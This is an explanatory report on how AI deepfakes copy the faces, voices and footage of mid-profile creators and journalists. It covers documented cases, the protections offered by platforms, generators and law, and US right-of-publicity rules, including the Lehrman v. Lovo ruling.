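# AI impersonation of mid-profile creators and the limits of likeness protection

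## What it means to copy a mid-profile creator

AI impersonation is the use of software to make a recognisable person appear to say, do or sell something they never said, did or sold. The result is commonly called a deepfake. Deepfakes first appeared in 2017, and the best-known early examples showed film stars and politicians. The tools work equally well on a dermatologist with a TikTok page or a student with a YouTube channel, because they need only footage, and anyone who publishes for a living has put plenty of it online.

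The law, the platforms and the makers of the tools all offer some protection against such copies. Much of it developed around famous people, and it is less clear how much it helps a working journalist or influencer who has no lawyer on call and no contact inside TikTok or Meta. It is least clear whether a company that sells video or voice generation can stop its customers from copying a person its staff have never heard of, and how anyone outside the company could tell.

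A person's likeness is their recognisable face, body or voice. A digital replica is a realistic computer-made representation that people can identify as a particular person's voice or appearance. A generator is a model or service that produces synthetic images, video or speech.

### Who is mid-profile

A mid-profile creator is a journalist, influencer or other publisher whose income or standing depends on being recognised by an audience, but who lacks a celebrity's legal and agency support. Follower counts are a poor test. Emily Schuman, who created the lifestyle blog Cupcakes and Cashmere, has more than 500,000 Instagram followers and a manager. But Meta removed a fake advertisement that used her face only after weeks of badgering, according to SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026), a commentary site's retelling of a Guardian report by Arielle Pardes. A court reporter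 with four thousand followers can be in much the same position, because sources and readers know the reporter's face but nobody has the job of protecting it.

Copying a mid-profile creator is profitable because the audience already trusts them. In a 2025 survey by the firm Matter Communications, cited by SmarterArticles, 71 per cent of consumers said they trusted recommendations from creators they follow more than advertisements from brands. These self-reports may not match what people buy, but advertisers act as if they do. The research firm eMarketer put US spending on creator marketing at 21.1 billion dollars for 2026. The material needed to make a copy is also easy to get. Alice Marwick of the Data & Society Research Institute told the Guardian that influencers have "hundreds of hours of footage and thousands of pictures" online.

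Journalists who are impersonated risk less sponsorship income than other creators, but more damage to their reputation. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, studied 100 journalists in 27 countries who were targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* (2026). Women made up 74 per cent of the journalists studied, a share that may not hold for journalists in general.

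### Ways of copying

A lip-sync edit is real footage of a person whose mouth has been redrawn by software to fit new speech. The user supplies a clip and a soundtrack. In each frame, the software covers the lower part of the face and paints in a mouth shaped to fit the sound at that instant. The hair, eyes, hands and room stay as the camera recorded them, so most of what a viewer sees is real. *Stolen Faces* (Bridgman, Chan, Hobson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such edit, which turned an American creator's video about dating into a commentary on Canadian job losses.

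A voice clone is synthetic speech made from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. The software reduces the recordings to a numerical description of the voice, then reads any text aloud in that voice. Lip-sync edits often come with a clone, but any plausible voice will convince viewers who have never heard the creator. Some copies are only partly synthetic. Talker News' *Doc claims AI account stole her face and voice* (2026) concerns a doctor, Lauren Wilkin, who found that an account selling hair products had taken dozens of her videos and used AI to give her an American accent.

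An avatar is a reusable synthetic presenter, modelled on a real person or invented, that can speak any script. Once it exists, each new video needs only a new script, whereas a lip-sync edit needs the original clip. Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian student with a YouTube channel about wellness, learned from her followers that someone had made an avatar of her. It appeared on Chinese apps as a Russian woman who wanted a Chinese husband and praised Russia's military. Voica (2024), in *Gen AI apps are cloning your likeness without consent*, traced the avatar to a Chinese company's cloning platform that had no measures against unauthorised copying. Voica works for Synthesia, which also sells avatars and so has a commercial reason to draw attention to careless vendors, but this doesn't affect Loiek's own account of what happened to her.

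A generator can also build an entirely new scene from a single photograph, which is what happened to Schuman.

In the reverse case, the copier keeps the creator's video and replaces only the face. In spring 2024, 404 Media's *‘AI Instagram Influencers’ Are Deepfaking Their Faces Onto Real Women’s Bodies* described accounts that did this in bulk. One invented model, "Adrianna Avellino", had 94,000 Instagram followers and a subscription page at five dollars a month, and her videos were largely real women's reels with a generated face added. 404 Media also found a tutorial that advised looking for reels by people of similar build and hair colour. It demonstrated the method on videos by someone with just over 2,000 followers. The practice has continued. Firstpost's *TikTok bans accounts using AI-manipulated videos of social media users* (2026) reported that in March 2026 TikTok banned accounts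 that had altered other users' videos to pose as Black women influencers.

Protections that look for a creator's face don't work well in the reverse case, where that face has been replaced. Paige Davis, interviewed for Tom's Guide's *Inside the dark market stealing real identities online*, recognised her voice, her outfit and even her seatbelt in a video that showed another woman's face. A search for Davis's face would have missed it. The video may not count as a digital replica of her either, since her voice and body come from a real recording and the computer-made part shows somebody else.

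A creator can also be copied without any use of their likeness. NPR's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) found accounts on which an invented person with an invented voice recited a real creator's monologue word for word, including the "ums". Likeness protection does not cover this, so protecting those creators will require protecting their words.

### From footage to viewer

Years ago, Schuman took a selfie in her car and posted it to Instagram. Somebody later put the photo through an AI generator, and an uploader bought advertising space from Meta to show the result. The ad ran in September 2026 and seemed to show her holding up a vial of GLP-1 medication, a class of weight-loss drug, on behalf of Gala, a telehealth company she had never heard of. She found out when followers who thought the endorsement was out of character filled her inbox with questions.

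A different protection could act at each point on that route, and each relies on somebody doing something.

| Point | Protection that could act there | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Public footage | Protective noise: small changes to a picture or recording that are meant to spoil a copy | The creator, who must add it before posting |
| Generator | A consent check, at which the user must prove that the person in the footage has agreed; a refusal to generate real people; a watermark in the output | The maker of the tool, who must build it in and keep it working |
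| Uploader | The right of publicity, a state-law right in the US to control commercial use of one's identity; newer laws on digital replicas; rules against false endorsements | Somebody who can identify the uploader and bring a case |
| Platform | Notice and takedown, a procedure in which a complaint obliges or prompts a platform to remove material; face and voice matching | The creator, who must find the copy or enrol in the matching, and the platform's reviewers |
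| Viewer | A label that marks the video as AI-generated | An honest uploader, or a platform that can detect the fake |

Only the first two can prevent a copy from being made, and protective noise does not help with a selfie that is already years old. Only a safeguard in the generator could have prevented the advertisement without Schuman having done anything beforehand, which is much of the reason to put safeguards there.

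Schuman could not choose which generator the copier used, and a copier blocked by a consent check in one tool can try another. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the learned numbers that determine its output, and run the model outside its maker's control. A user who does this can remove a consent check or filter, so the safeguards that bind customers of a hosted service do not bind that user.

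Platforms can look for copies of a creator using templates, which are numerical summaries of a face or voice. Software measures how similar a creator's template is to the templates of new uploads. A loose similarity threshold produces false matches between different people, while a strict one lets altered copies through.

Looking closely at a video has become a less reliable way for viewers to spot a fake. Barbara Whitaker, verification editor at AP News, told Digiday that some of the old tells, such as extra fingers, no longer exist. Schuman's followers recognized the GLP-1 advertisement as fake because they knew her and a drug endorsement did not sound like her. Strangers don't know her, and an advertiser can show the video to as many of them as its budget allows.

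### Three separate questions

Arguments about copies often conflate whether the uploader had permission to use the person's identity, whether the copy deceives viewers, and how the material is removed. These questions can have different answers in the same case.

A creator can agree to represent a brand without agreeing to every use of her likeness. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* reports that a lifestyle creator has sued the underwear company EBY. She had agreed to be a brand ambassador, and she alleges that the company then used AI to make a video in which she appeared partially nude. If her allegation is true, viewers who took her for an EBY ambassador were right, but the company still used her identity in a way she had never accepted. A consent check that recorded only her agreement with EBY would have approved the video.

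A video can deceive viewers without using anyone's likeness. The invented TikTok presenters recited creators' words, including those of Ali Palmer, who is based in Dallas. They did not use her face or voice, so permission to use those was not at issue, but viewers thought a real person was talking to them. NPR found that TikTok's policies did not appear to forbid the copying, though they required a label on realistic AI-generated material. Labels appeared on the accounts' videos after the story ran. The labels addressed the deception for viewers who read them but did not help Palmer, whose own reports to TikTok had brought no result.

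Removal depends heavily on the type of complaint. When Davis asked her followers to report the face-swapped video, thousands did. Within 48 hours the platform, either TikTok or Instagram, had rejected every report with the same notice that the "AI girl" did not break community standards. The video later disappeared for two days and came back. It was finally removed after an intellectual-property claim, which involved a 20-minute form requiring government identification, timestamps and formal legal language. The reviewers who rejected the earlier reports may have been right that the video wasn't offensive, but the question of whose video it was came up only in the intellectual-property claim.

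That second form worked because Davis had made the video. Not every creator can use it, since a television journalist's employer usually owns the footage, and an avatar may contain none of the creator's original frames. In US law, an altered copy normally still needs the owner's permission unless it qualifies as fair use, and a video that changes only the face has a weak claim to fair use. Fortune (2024), reporting on face-swapped copies of another creator's videos, was therefore too generous to the copier when it wrote that copyright law protects the practice through an exception for slightly altered works. Its point that small alterations make stolen images harder for automated systems to detect is sounder.

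### What fame changes

The AI generator would have offered a film star in Schuman's place some protection. Several companies have put famous names on a blocklist, a list of terms that their tools refuse in written requests. The people who compile these lists are unlikely to think of a lifestyle blogger or a regional reporter. Less famous names also tend to belong to several people, so blocking one person's name would block the others. Users can avoid the blocklist altogether by uploading a selfie or a video clip instead of typing a name. A company could compare uploads with a stored set of famous faces, but it has no such set for everyone else, and building one would mean collecting the faces of millions of people.

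The market value of a star's identity is easy to show because advertisers have already paid for it. A creator who sells sponsorships also has a market rate, but it may be lower than the cost of a lawsuit. A journalist whose employer forbids endorsements may have no market rate to cite, even though a fake advertisement could do more damage to a journalist than to an actor.

Celebrities also have agents and lawyers who look for copies and know whom to call. Hiring a lawyer for a single dispute is a weaker substitute. *Creepy Skincare Brand Stole People's Faces For Their AI Video Ads*, a post on the partisan American blog Wonkette, describes the complaint of a creator named Lorre, who said a skincare brand had built an AI version of her from footage of her own podcast. She and another target had lawyers send cease-and-desist letters, and the brand blocked them both.

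Platforms sometimes build the distinction into their tools. In November 2026 TikTok introduced a detection tool for public figures (Euronews, *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures*, 2026). It lets politicians and accounts with large followings find and report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent, according to an Agence France-Presse report (Noovo Info, *Contenus générés par l’IA*, 2026). Loiek, or a local reporter with a small account, would probably not qualify. Digiday reported that YouTube had opened its own detection tool to anyone earlier in the year, so TikTok's restriction probably has more to do with cost or the risk of abuse than with technical limits.

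## How creators and journalists have been copied

The evidence on copied creators comes from two studies, a few incident databases, and accounts that people gave reporters after finding copies of themselves. The individual accounts show what a copier took and why more clearly than the studies, which cover many copies in little detail.

### The Stolen Faces network

Ashley Hetherington, an American creator, posted a four-minute video about dating on TikTok on 17 June 2026. On 25 October, an altered version that turned it into a commentary on Canadian job losses appeared on an Instagram account called Raven, which Instagram labels as based in China. Bridgman and colleagues at the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, linked Raven to a wider network by looking for accounts that shared its format, titles, captions and typing errors. They found at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok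 and 36 on Instagram. Shared typos are good evidence of a common operator, because strangers seldom misspell the same caption in the same way. But a few of the 293 could be unrelated accounts that copied the captions, typos included.

Between 7 August and 4 November 2026 the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million plays, 82 per cent of them on TikTok. Over that period the network grew from three accounts posting a combined two videos a day to 157 accounts posting a combined 108. All the accounts were still active on 11 November, the day before the study came out. On 13 November TikTok said it had taken down accounts associated with the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026). TikTok could not remove the 36 accounts on Instagram.

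A few stories drew a large share of the plays. The most popular was a false story that President Trump gave Canada a 48-hour ultimatum and Prime Minister Mark Carney responded by cancelling 8 billion dollars in US defence contracts. It appeared in 161 videos on 129 accounts, according to CityNews' *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (2026). Those videos made up 5 per cent of the total but drew 23 per cent of the plays, or 5.1 million. The network's accounts had about 30,500 TikTok followers in Canada and the United States, roughly 120 per account, but their videos drew some 18 million plays on TikTok. Most of the audience therefore probably came from TikTok's recommendation feed, and most of those viewers had probably never heard of the people whose faces they were watching.

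To show that Raven had reused Hetherington's footage, the researchers lined up the two videos and measured the correlation between their pixels in different parts of the picture. Identical images score 1 and unrelated images score about 0. Over the 21 seconds that Raven had copied, the median score was 0.90 for the hair, 0.84 for the eyes and 0.61 for the mouth. Hair would not fall the same way for 21 seconds in two separate recordings, so the high scores point to the same recording. They fall short of 1 probably because platforms compress a video again at each upload. The mouth scores well above 0 because it is in the same place on the same face, in the same light, but its lower score is what one would expect if software had repainted only that part. The copier looped the 21 seconds forwards and backwards to fill Raven's 200-second reel.

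Comparing a fake with the original clip works only for someone who has found the original. The fakes on another Instagram account in the network could be detected without it. Between 23 and 30 October, the account posted six reels that used the same clip of the creator Andrei Jikh with six different scripts. His head, eyes and shoulders move identically in all six, and only the mouth differs. In one reel he appears to say that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States. A viewer who saw only one of the reels would have had nothing to compare it with.

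None of the network's videos disclosed the use of AI. TikTok put its AI label on 4 per cent of the videos built on real creators' footage, and Bridgman and colleagues think the real footage probably kept the rest from being flagged. Few commenters seemed to notice either. Only 6.3 per cent called a video inauthentic or propaganda, while one in ten addressed the narrator as a real person, with thanks, praise or advice to check the facts. Commenters are a small and unrepresentative part of an audience, and people who spot a fake may simply scroll past it, but the figures give no sign that viewers could reliably recognise the fakes.

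The purpose of the network is unknown. The topics were political. Canada was the subject of 84 per cent of the videos, and the trade war with the United States accounted for 71 per cent of views. But the accounts took both sides of the dispute, and narrators presented themselves as Canadian in some videos and American in others. The accounts did not promote any foreign government's position and had no visible way of making money, unlike a network of 340 Facebook pages that the same research centre had described in June. The researchers suggest that the operators could be building audiences to use later, testing a tool or service, or working for somebody who wants to influence Canadians. The only clues to the operators' location are posting times that fit East or Southeast Asia and some Chinese-language settings.

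Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old political commentator with hundreds of thousands of followers, was posting about Alberta's referendum in October when followers sent him similar videos of himself. The clips used his own footage with an AI voice over it, as Serapio (2026) reports in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*. It is not clear whether they came from the same network. Bennett was in some ways worse placed than Hetherington, because his followers expect to hear his opinions on Alberta, while hers would find it odd to hear her on tariffs.

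### Journalists

It is not clear how Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found the 100 journalists in its study of deepfakes. RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)*, a guide for journalists that draws on the study, gives no search method and calls the documented cases "only the visible part" of something much larger. The study's opening, as reproduced in Ground News' *Analysis of 100 Deepfakes* (2026), also calls the list not exhaustive. The 100 are therefore cases that came to RSF's attention, and they are unlikely to include journalists whose deepfakes drew little notice.

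Pornographic deepfakes nearly always show women, which may partly explain why RSF (2026) found that most of the 100 were women. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the guide describes scams as the most common kind of copy. In some, the journalist appears to sell cosmetics, food supplements or financial services. In others, the copier stages a fake arrest or a fight involving the journalist to get viewers to click on a fraudulent link. Scammers often buy sponsored posts to spread these videos, and one journalist can face hundreds of them at once.

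Gabriel Mellqvist, a Swedish financial journalist, appeared in a fake advertisement for an investment platform. About 500 investors lost some 500 million kronor (46 million euros), according to Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists’ safety and press freedom*. Mellqvist has said the damage to his reputation frustrates him.

Impersonators also use journalists' faces to make false news credible, or to discredit the journalists by attributing invented statements to them. In September 2025 a Facebook video showed the Portuguese presenter Pedro Benevides appearing to claim that the government had conspired with drug companies during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2024 a Russian-aligned network of news portals published a copy of the France 24 anchor Julien Fanciulli announcing that President Macron had postponed a trip to Kyiv because of an assassination plot. RSF also cites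 the Slovak journalist Monika Todova, whose cloned voice seemed to be discussing election rigging with a politician. That recording dates from September 2023, three months before the study's period begins, so it is not one of the 100 cases.

Many of the images harassers make are meant to humiliate a journalist and give hostile groups something to pass around, not to deceive anybody, so it makes little difference to the victim if viewers know they are fake. RSF describes journalists shown as jihadists, as pigs, in military uniform and in invented sexual scenes. Some cases combine deception and harassment. An AI-manipulated video of the Serbian journalist Dinko Gruhonjić appeared to show him speaking warmly of a war criminal. Legitimate media outlets shared it, nationalist politicians accused him of treason, and death threats followed. The machine-written summary of RSF's findings in OECD's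 *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide* (2026) also lists physical threats, along with defamation and harassment.

Free Press Unlimited, a Dutch press-freedom organisation, counted 58 incidents involving AI between 2022 and 2026 in a European database to which journalists report attacks. Seventeen were scams, 16 had links to Russian disinformation campaigns, five were sexual and five were political intimidation. The other 15 fell outside these four categories. Scams ranked first, as they did in RSF's count, but by only one case. The figure for sexual deepfakes looks too low. Free Press Unlimited cites estimates that 96 to 98 per cent of all deepfakes are non-consensual sexual material, and it easily found websites carrying explicit fakes of 13 Dutch women, three of them journalists. Victims may not know about such images, or may not want to report them.

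Both collections also lean towards better-known journalists. RSF notes that scams very often target television and digital journalists because the public knows their faces. A national news anchor also has an employer with a legal department. A freelance reporter or local columnist is closer to a mid-profile creator, but the counts are of little use for estimating how often such people are copied.

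### Creators copied one at a time

The best-documented motive for copying influencers is sales. Michel Janse, an American who posted about travel, home decor and wedding planning, was on her honeymoon when followers warned her about a YouTube commercial. The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that the ad showed her likeness in her real bedroom and clothes, promoting an erectile dysfunction supplement and describing a partner who did not exist. The copier seems to have started from her most popular video, an emotional account of her divorce, which suited the ad because it already showed her talking frankly to a camera about a relationship.

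The methods have since needed less and less material from the creator. Emily Schuman's weight-loss advertisement began with one selfie, and it was one of at least three fabrications. SmarterArticles reports that another version of her, with darker hair, applied foundation for a cosmetics brand called Meroda, while generated images of her on TikTok promoted a blood-testing company called Superpower. The three companies are unrelated, and they did not necessarily choose her themselves. Net Influencer reported that Skaind, a skincare brand that used an AI version of the podcaster Arielle Lorre, blamed an outside agency. Skaind said the agency had used AI tools to produce its American advertising, and that its own marketing staff had not realised the woman was a real, recognisable person. The company had every reason to offer this explanation, but it is plausible, because most marketing staff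 would not recognise a mid-profile creator.

The case of Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian with a small channel, is also from 2024 but is harder to classify. Avatars with her face appeared on Chinese apps, where they praised Russia's military, which looks political, and said they wanted a Chinese husband, which looks more like a way to attract male viewers. The copier had no use for her opinions or her channel and wanted a young woman who could pass for Russian.

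Other copiers use a creator's videos to attract followers to an invented person. Paige Davis learned of her copy when a friend and a follower sent her the video, in which only the face had been changed. Tom's Guide lists clicks, affiliate payments and inflated engagement as possible reasons for such swaps. In January 2026, a comment under one of her videos directed Gracie Nielson, a fashion and lifestyle influencer with over 600,000 followers, to a TikTok clip of a woman with a different face. Nielson owned the same outfit, and the clip matched a video she had posted months earlier shot for shot, down to the corner of her home in the background. Her case is described in News Controller's *AI influencers are here* (2026), a blog's copy of what appears to be a Business Insider article.

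Fortune reported that in 2023 Ashley Suarez learned that someone calling herself Elizabeth Reid had put another face on Suarez's pictures, built a large following with them and taken money from fans. People recognised the room because Suarez made most of her TikToks in her parents' home. 404 Media's *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry* describes a review of more than 1,000 AI-generated Instagram accounts. Hundreds of them featured invented influencers in videos taken from real models and adult performers. The accounts linked to dating sites, subscription pages and AI apps. Some of the creators told reporters that competition from AI content was making it harder to earn a living.

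This kind of copying does different damage from an advertisement like Janse's. An account that did not have to buy the clothes or film the video takes some of the attention that Nielson's own ideas and work would have earned. Viewers don't think worse of Nielson, because they don't connect her with the woman in the yellow top.

The same motive probably lies behind the TikTok accounts that use invented people to recite creators' words, though NPR could not identify their operators. Two of the accounts had about 10,000 followers each and followed nobody. Many of their videos showed Black personas that Hany Farid, a digital-forensics researcher at Berkeley, called "low-quality deepfakes". In one, about Meghan Markle dancing in a delivery room, the speaker had a British accent that was absent from other videos. Viewers who saw only one video would not notice the change.

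### Motives and materials

| Person copied | What the copier kept | What the copier changed | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel Janse (2024) | Face, bedroom, clothes | Words | Sales |
| Emily Schuman (2026) | Face, from a selfie | Scene, pose, product in hand | Sales |
| Gabriel Mellqvist | Identity and reputation as a financial journalist | Words | Sales (investment fraud) |
| Ashley Hetherington, Andrei Jikh (2026) | Face, body, movements | Mouth, voice, words | Political content, purpose unknown |
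| Cole Bennett (2026) | Face and footage | Voice, words | Politics |
| Olga Loiek (2024) | Face | Nationality, words | Mixed or unclear |
| Dinko Gruhonjić (2024) | Identity | Words | Harassment |
| Paige Davis (2026) | Voice, body, outfit, background | Face | Audience theft |
| Gracie Nielson (2026) | Outfit, pose, room, sequence of shots | Face | Audience theft |
| Ali Palmer (2025) | Words | Face and voice | Probably audience theft |

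Copiers who sell, persuade or harass keep the creator's face, because a fake endorsement relies on trust in the creator and a smear needs a victim whom people recognise. Copiers who steal audiences remove the face, because they want the followers to belong to a new persona and the creator's face would help people trace the videos back to her.

The middle rows fit this pattern less neatly. The operators behind the Hetherington and Jikh videos kept the creators' faces but did not use their names or reputations. It was apparently enough that a stranger who had never heard of Hetherington would see a real woman in a real room. Because this kind of copier can use one creator as easily as another, the network could have taken another dating video if Hetherington had been able to block every use of her face. A safeguard that protects only enrolled people would therefore shift this kind of copying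 to other creators, and would reduce it only if enrolment were very wide.

It is also hard to tell a copier's motive from the subject of a video. A government, a seller of accounts or someone testing software could all have a use for an invented ultimatum from a president, and the operators of the Stolen Faces network could be any of these. Rules that cover a single purpose, such as advertising or elections, may therefore not apply to a copy whose purpose nobody can establish.

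### How common copying is

Neither the Stolen Faces study nor RSF's study measures how common copying is. Bridgman and colleagues followed shared features from account to account inside one network, so a copier who worked alone or wrote his own captions would not have appeared in their results. Their figure of 3,201 counts videos, not people, and a single clip can supply six or more of those videos. RSF collected cases without surveying journalists, so its 100 cases don't show what share of the profession has been copied. The two studies together don't show a trend either, because they cover different periods, platforms and kinds of victim.

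Creators also tend to discover copies by luck. Janse, Schuman, Loiek and Bennett heard from their followers, Davis from a friend and a follower, and Nielson from a comment. RSF reports that journalists, too, usually learn of a copy from relatives, viewers or angry strangers who have lost money. Someone who knows the creator therefore has to see the copy. This can take a long time if the video circulates in another country or language, or if a recommendation feed shows it mostly to strangers. Reporters are likely to hear about creators with larger or more attentive audiences, so people with small followings are probably under-represented.

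IdentifAI, a deepfake detection company, has published a broader count. It recorded 3,165 incidents in March 2026, up from four in January 2020, Digiday reported. Some of that rise must reflect more searching and more press coverage, and the count includes politicians, celebrities and invented events as well as creators. The total is also probably far too low. At 108 videos a day, the Stolen Faces network alone would produce about 3,200 in a month. One incident may include many videos, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but a monthly world total that one network could match cannot be close to complete.

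The closest thing to a rate of AI impersonation comes from a 2025 survey by UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. It covered 641 women in 119 countries who were human rights defenders, activists, journalists or other media workers. Six per cent had been victims of deepfakes, according to UN News (2026), and 12 per cent had had personal images shared without their consent. The deepfake figure represents only about 38 people, and women who had suffered online abuse may have been more willing to answer. The survey did not cover men, and lifestyle influencers like Schuman or Nielson fall outside the groups it describes.

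## What the right of publicity gives a person who is not famous

At its core, the right of publicity bans using a person's identity to sell things without permission, so it suits a fake endorsement like Emily Schuman's better than it suits most other copies. Because the federal version, the NO FAKES bill, is only a proposal, a copied creator has to rely mainly on state law. The leading AI cases come from New York and California, whose rules differ in ways that matter to somebody without a lawyer.

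New York's right of publicity began with a case brought by a young woman who was not famous. In 1902 the state's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on its advertising without asking her. The outcry led the legislature to pass the country's first privacy law the next year, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*. That statute is still the only source of the right in the state.

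### What a claim requires

Section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law (New York State Senate, *Right of privacy*) makes it a misdemeanor to use a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Under section 51 (New York State Senate, *Action for injunction and for damages*), "any person" whose identity a business has used this way within the state can sue. A court can order the business to stop and award damages for the injury. If the business acted knowingly, the jury can add exemplary damages, which are meant as punishment.

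California protects the right through both a statute, *Civil Code section 3344* (current text on Public.Law), and common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. Under the common law, the plaintiff must show that the defendant used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her.

| | New York, sections 50 and 51 | California, section 3344 | California common law |
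|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant used | Name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice, within the state | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | Any recognisable part of a person's identity |
| Purpose | Advertising or trade | On products, or to advertise or sell | The defendant's advantage, commercial or otherwise |
| Consent that defeats the claim | Written | Prior, in any form | Any |
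| Must the defendant have known? | Only for exemplary damages | Yes | No |
| Must the plaintiff be famous? | No | No | No, except perhaps for an imitated voice |
| Minimum award | None | $750 | None |
| Legal fees | Each side pays its own | The loser pays the winner's | Each side pays its own |

None of the three requires the plaintiff to be famous. In California, she also doesn't need to have made money from her identity before someone else did, according to Trellis' *Misappropriation of Name or Likeness in California*, which cites a 2011 appeal, *Orthopedic Systems v. Schlein*. Fame does affect damages, because the usual measure of the loss is the fee the plaintiff could have charged. For a creator with a low rate or none, California's $750 minimum may be most of the award. She can also claim the profits from the use. She has to prove only the gross revenue it brought in, and the defendant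 has to prove its expenses.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the fee rule in section 3344 as a right of the "prevailing party", so a creator who sues and loses can end up paying the company's lawyers as well as her own.

The requirement of knowledge could also defeat a section 3344 claim. If Skaind's staff really believed the AI version of Arielle Lorre was an invented woman, the company has a defense under that section, but not against an ordinary damages claim in New York or at common law. Such a mistake is more believable when the person is less famous.

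Fame may matter most when a voice is cloned. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court considered a car commercial in which one of Bette Midler's former backing singers imitated her. The court held that section 3344 did not help Midler because the voice in the commercial was the other singer's. It allowed her common-law claim, but limited its holding to a distinctive voice that is "widely known". A voice clone also contains no recording of the person, so a defendant can argue that it is only an imitation. If a court agreed, a podcaster with a small audience could not use section 3344's $750 minimum or fee rule, and her common-law claim might fail because too few people know her voice.

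The text of section 3344 in force since January 2026 does not mention digital replicas, although some legal commentary says that amendments passed in 2025 closed this gap. According to CalMatters, the bill that amended the section, SB 683, would have extended it to digital replicas only if a second bill, SB 11, also became law. SB 683 did speed up removal, since a defendant now normally has two business days to comply if a creator wins a court order. A 2026 bill on digital replicas, SB 1111, cleared a committee by nine votes to none on 30 June, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Even if it passed, it would ordinarily take effect in January 2027, so it would not govern a copy made in 2026.

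All these rules leave out many of the copies that creators and journalists face. Neither the network that copied Ashley Hetherington nor the video that smeared Dinko Gruhonjić advertised anything, which makes "advertising or trade" hard to prove. California's common law covers non-commercial advantage in principle, but a court would have to decide what advantage an unknown operator had gained.

The person who copied Paige Davis replaced only her face, so she would be better off in New York. Courts there look at the quality and quantity of the identifiable features shown, which need not include a face. For a claim over the picture, California's statute requires that a viewer be able to tell with the naked eye that the person shown is the plaintiff. She could still rely on her voice there, since the copy kept her real recording.

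### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York, and neither is famous. By their account, Lovo, a company that sells synthetic narration, hired them anonymously through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Lehrman received $1,200 for recordings that the buyer promised to use only for academic research. Sage received $400 for what the buyer called test scripts for radio ads. In July 2023 they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling clones of both their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman, and that Kyle Snow was apparently the software's default voice.

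The actors sued Lovo in May 2024. In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy. The ruling therefore determines which claims can go forward, not whether Lovo did what the actors allege.

The main federal claim was false association under the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute. This claim covers false suggestions that a person endorses or is connected with a product. Lovo argued that the statute could not protect a voice and that the actors were not celebrities. Oetken rejected both arguments. He wrote that a plaintiff needs only enough recognition for consumers to be confused, but that a completely anonymous face would not qualify because nobody would take a stranger's appearance for an endorsement.

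The trademark claim failed because trademark law protects things that tell a buyer where a product comes from, and the actors' voices were the product itself. Clients paid Lehrman to narrate, not to endorse their goods. Oetken relied on a 1990 case in which Babe Ruth's daughters lost a suit over photographs in a baseball calendar. The photographs were the calendar's contents and did not indicate who had made or approved it, so Ruth's fame was irrelevant. Oetken was also concerned that, because trademark infringement does not require intent, treating Lehrman's voice as a trademark would let him sue a newcomer who happened to sound like him.

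Under this reasoning, an influencer shown in a fake advertisement could still have a claim. Schuman does sell endorsements, and the ad made it look as though she had given one. The hard part would be proving that consumers were likely to be confused. In two recent cases, the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled against professional models on that point after strip clubs used their pictures in advertising. Schuman has messages from followers who asked whether the endorsement was real. If a fake ad reached mostly strangers, the creator would have less evidence, because people who have never heard of her cannot mistake the ad for her endorsement.

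The actors also sued under the Lanham Act's other main ground, false advertising. Lovo had told subscribers that its voices came with full commercial rights. Oetken held that this was a statement about licensing, and the Act covers only false statements about a product's nature, characteristics, qualities or geographic origin. He added that the actors lost work because Lovo was cheaper, not because of anything false in its advertising.

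Copyright helped only where Lovo had used an actual recording. Sage could pursue her claim over a clip of her real voice that Lovo had played to investors and posted online. The claim over the clones failed because copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, so it does not stop anyone from making a new recording that imitates them, however exactly. The claim that Lovo's customers had infringed copyright failed for the same reason. Oetken dismissed the claim over training the software because the actors had not explained in their complaint what training involves, but he let them try again.

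The New York publicity claim survived all of Lovo's objections. Lovo argued that because the legislature had added digital replicas of dead people to the law, it must have meant to leave out the living. Oetken answered that no amendment was necessary because New York's courts had already treated a computer-generated image of a living person as a "portrait", and he saw no reason to treat a voice differently. He also found it irrelevant that Lovo had given the clones invented names.

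The closest question was whether the suit came in time. New York allows one year to sue, and the year starts when the material first appears, whether or not the person knows about it. Lovo had published the clones well over a year before the suit. Oetken let the claim continue because the software kept producing new clips, and each new publication can restart the year. A single fixed advertisement does not restart it. Creators tend to find copies by luck, so if an ad runs unnoticed for a year in another part of the country, it could be too late to sue by the time a follower mentions it.

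The consumer-protection claim, based on the same promise of commercial rights, went ahead because New York's statutes have no equivalent of the Lanham Act's list. Subscribers who used the clones commercially could be breaking the publicity law themselves, so they had bought something worth less than Lovo said. The actors could sue as competitors who had lost customers because of that promise, which few copied creators could do. The appeals court had treated the use of models' pictures in advertising as a private dispute, but Oetken distinguished that case because Lovo resold the voices to the public. A creator could probably use the consumer statutes against a company that sells a clone of her, but not against one that only puts her in an ad.

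The actors' contract claims also survived, because the buyer had made its promises in written Fiverr messages. Most creators have no agreement with the person who copied them, so they can't bring a contract claim. The fraud claim failed, partly because it repeated the contract claim. The claims for unjust enrichment, conversion (taking property) and unfair competition failed too, because New York's publicity statute displaces most other state claims over the use of a person's identity.

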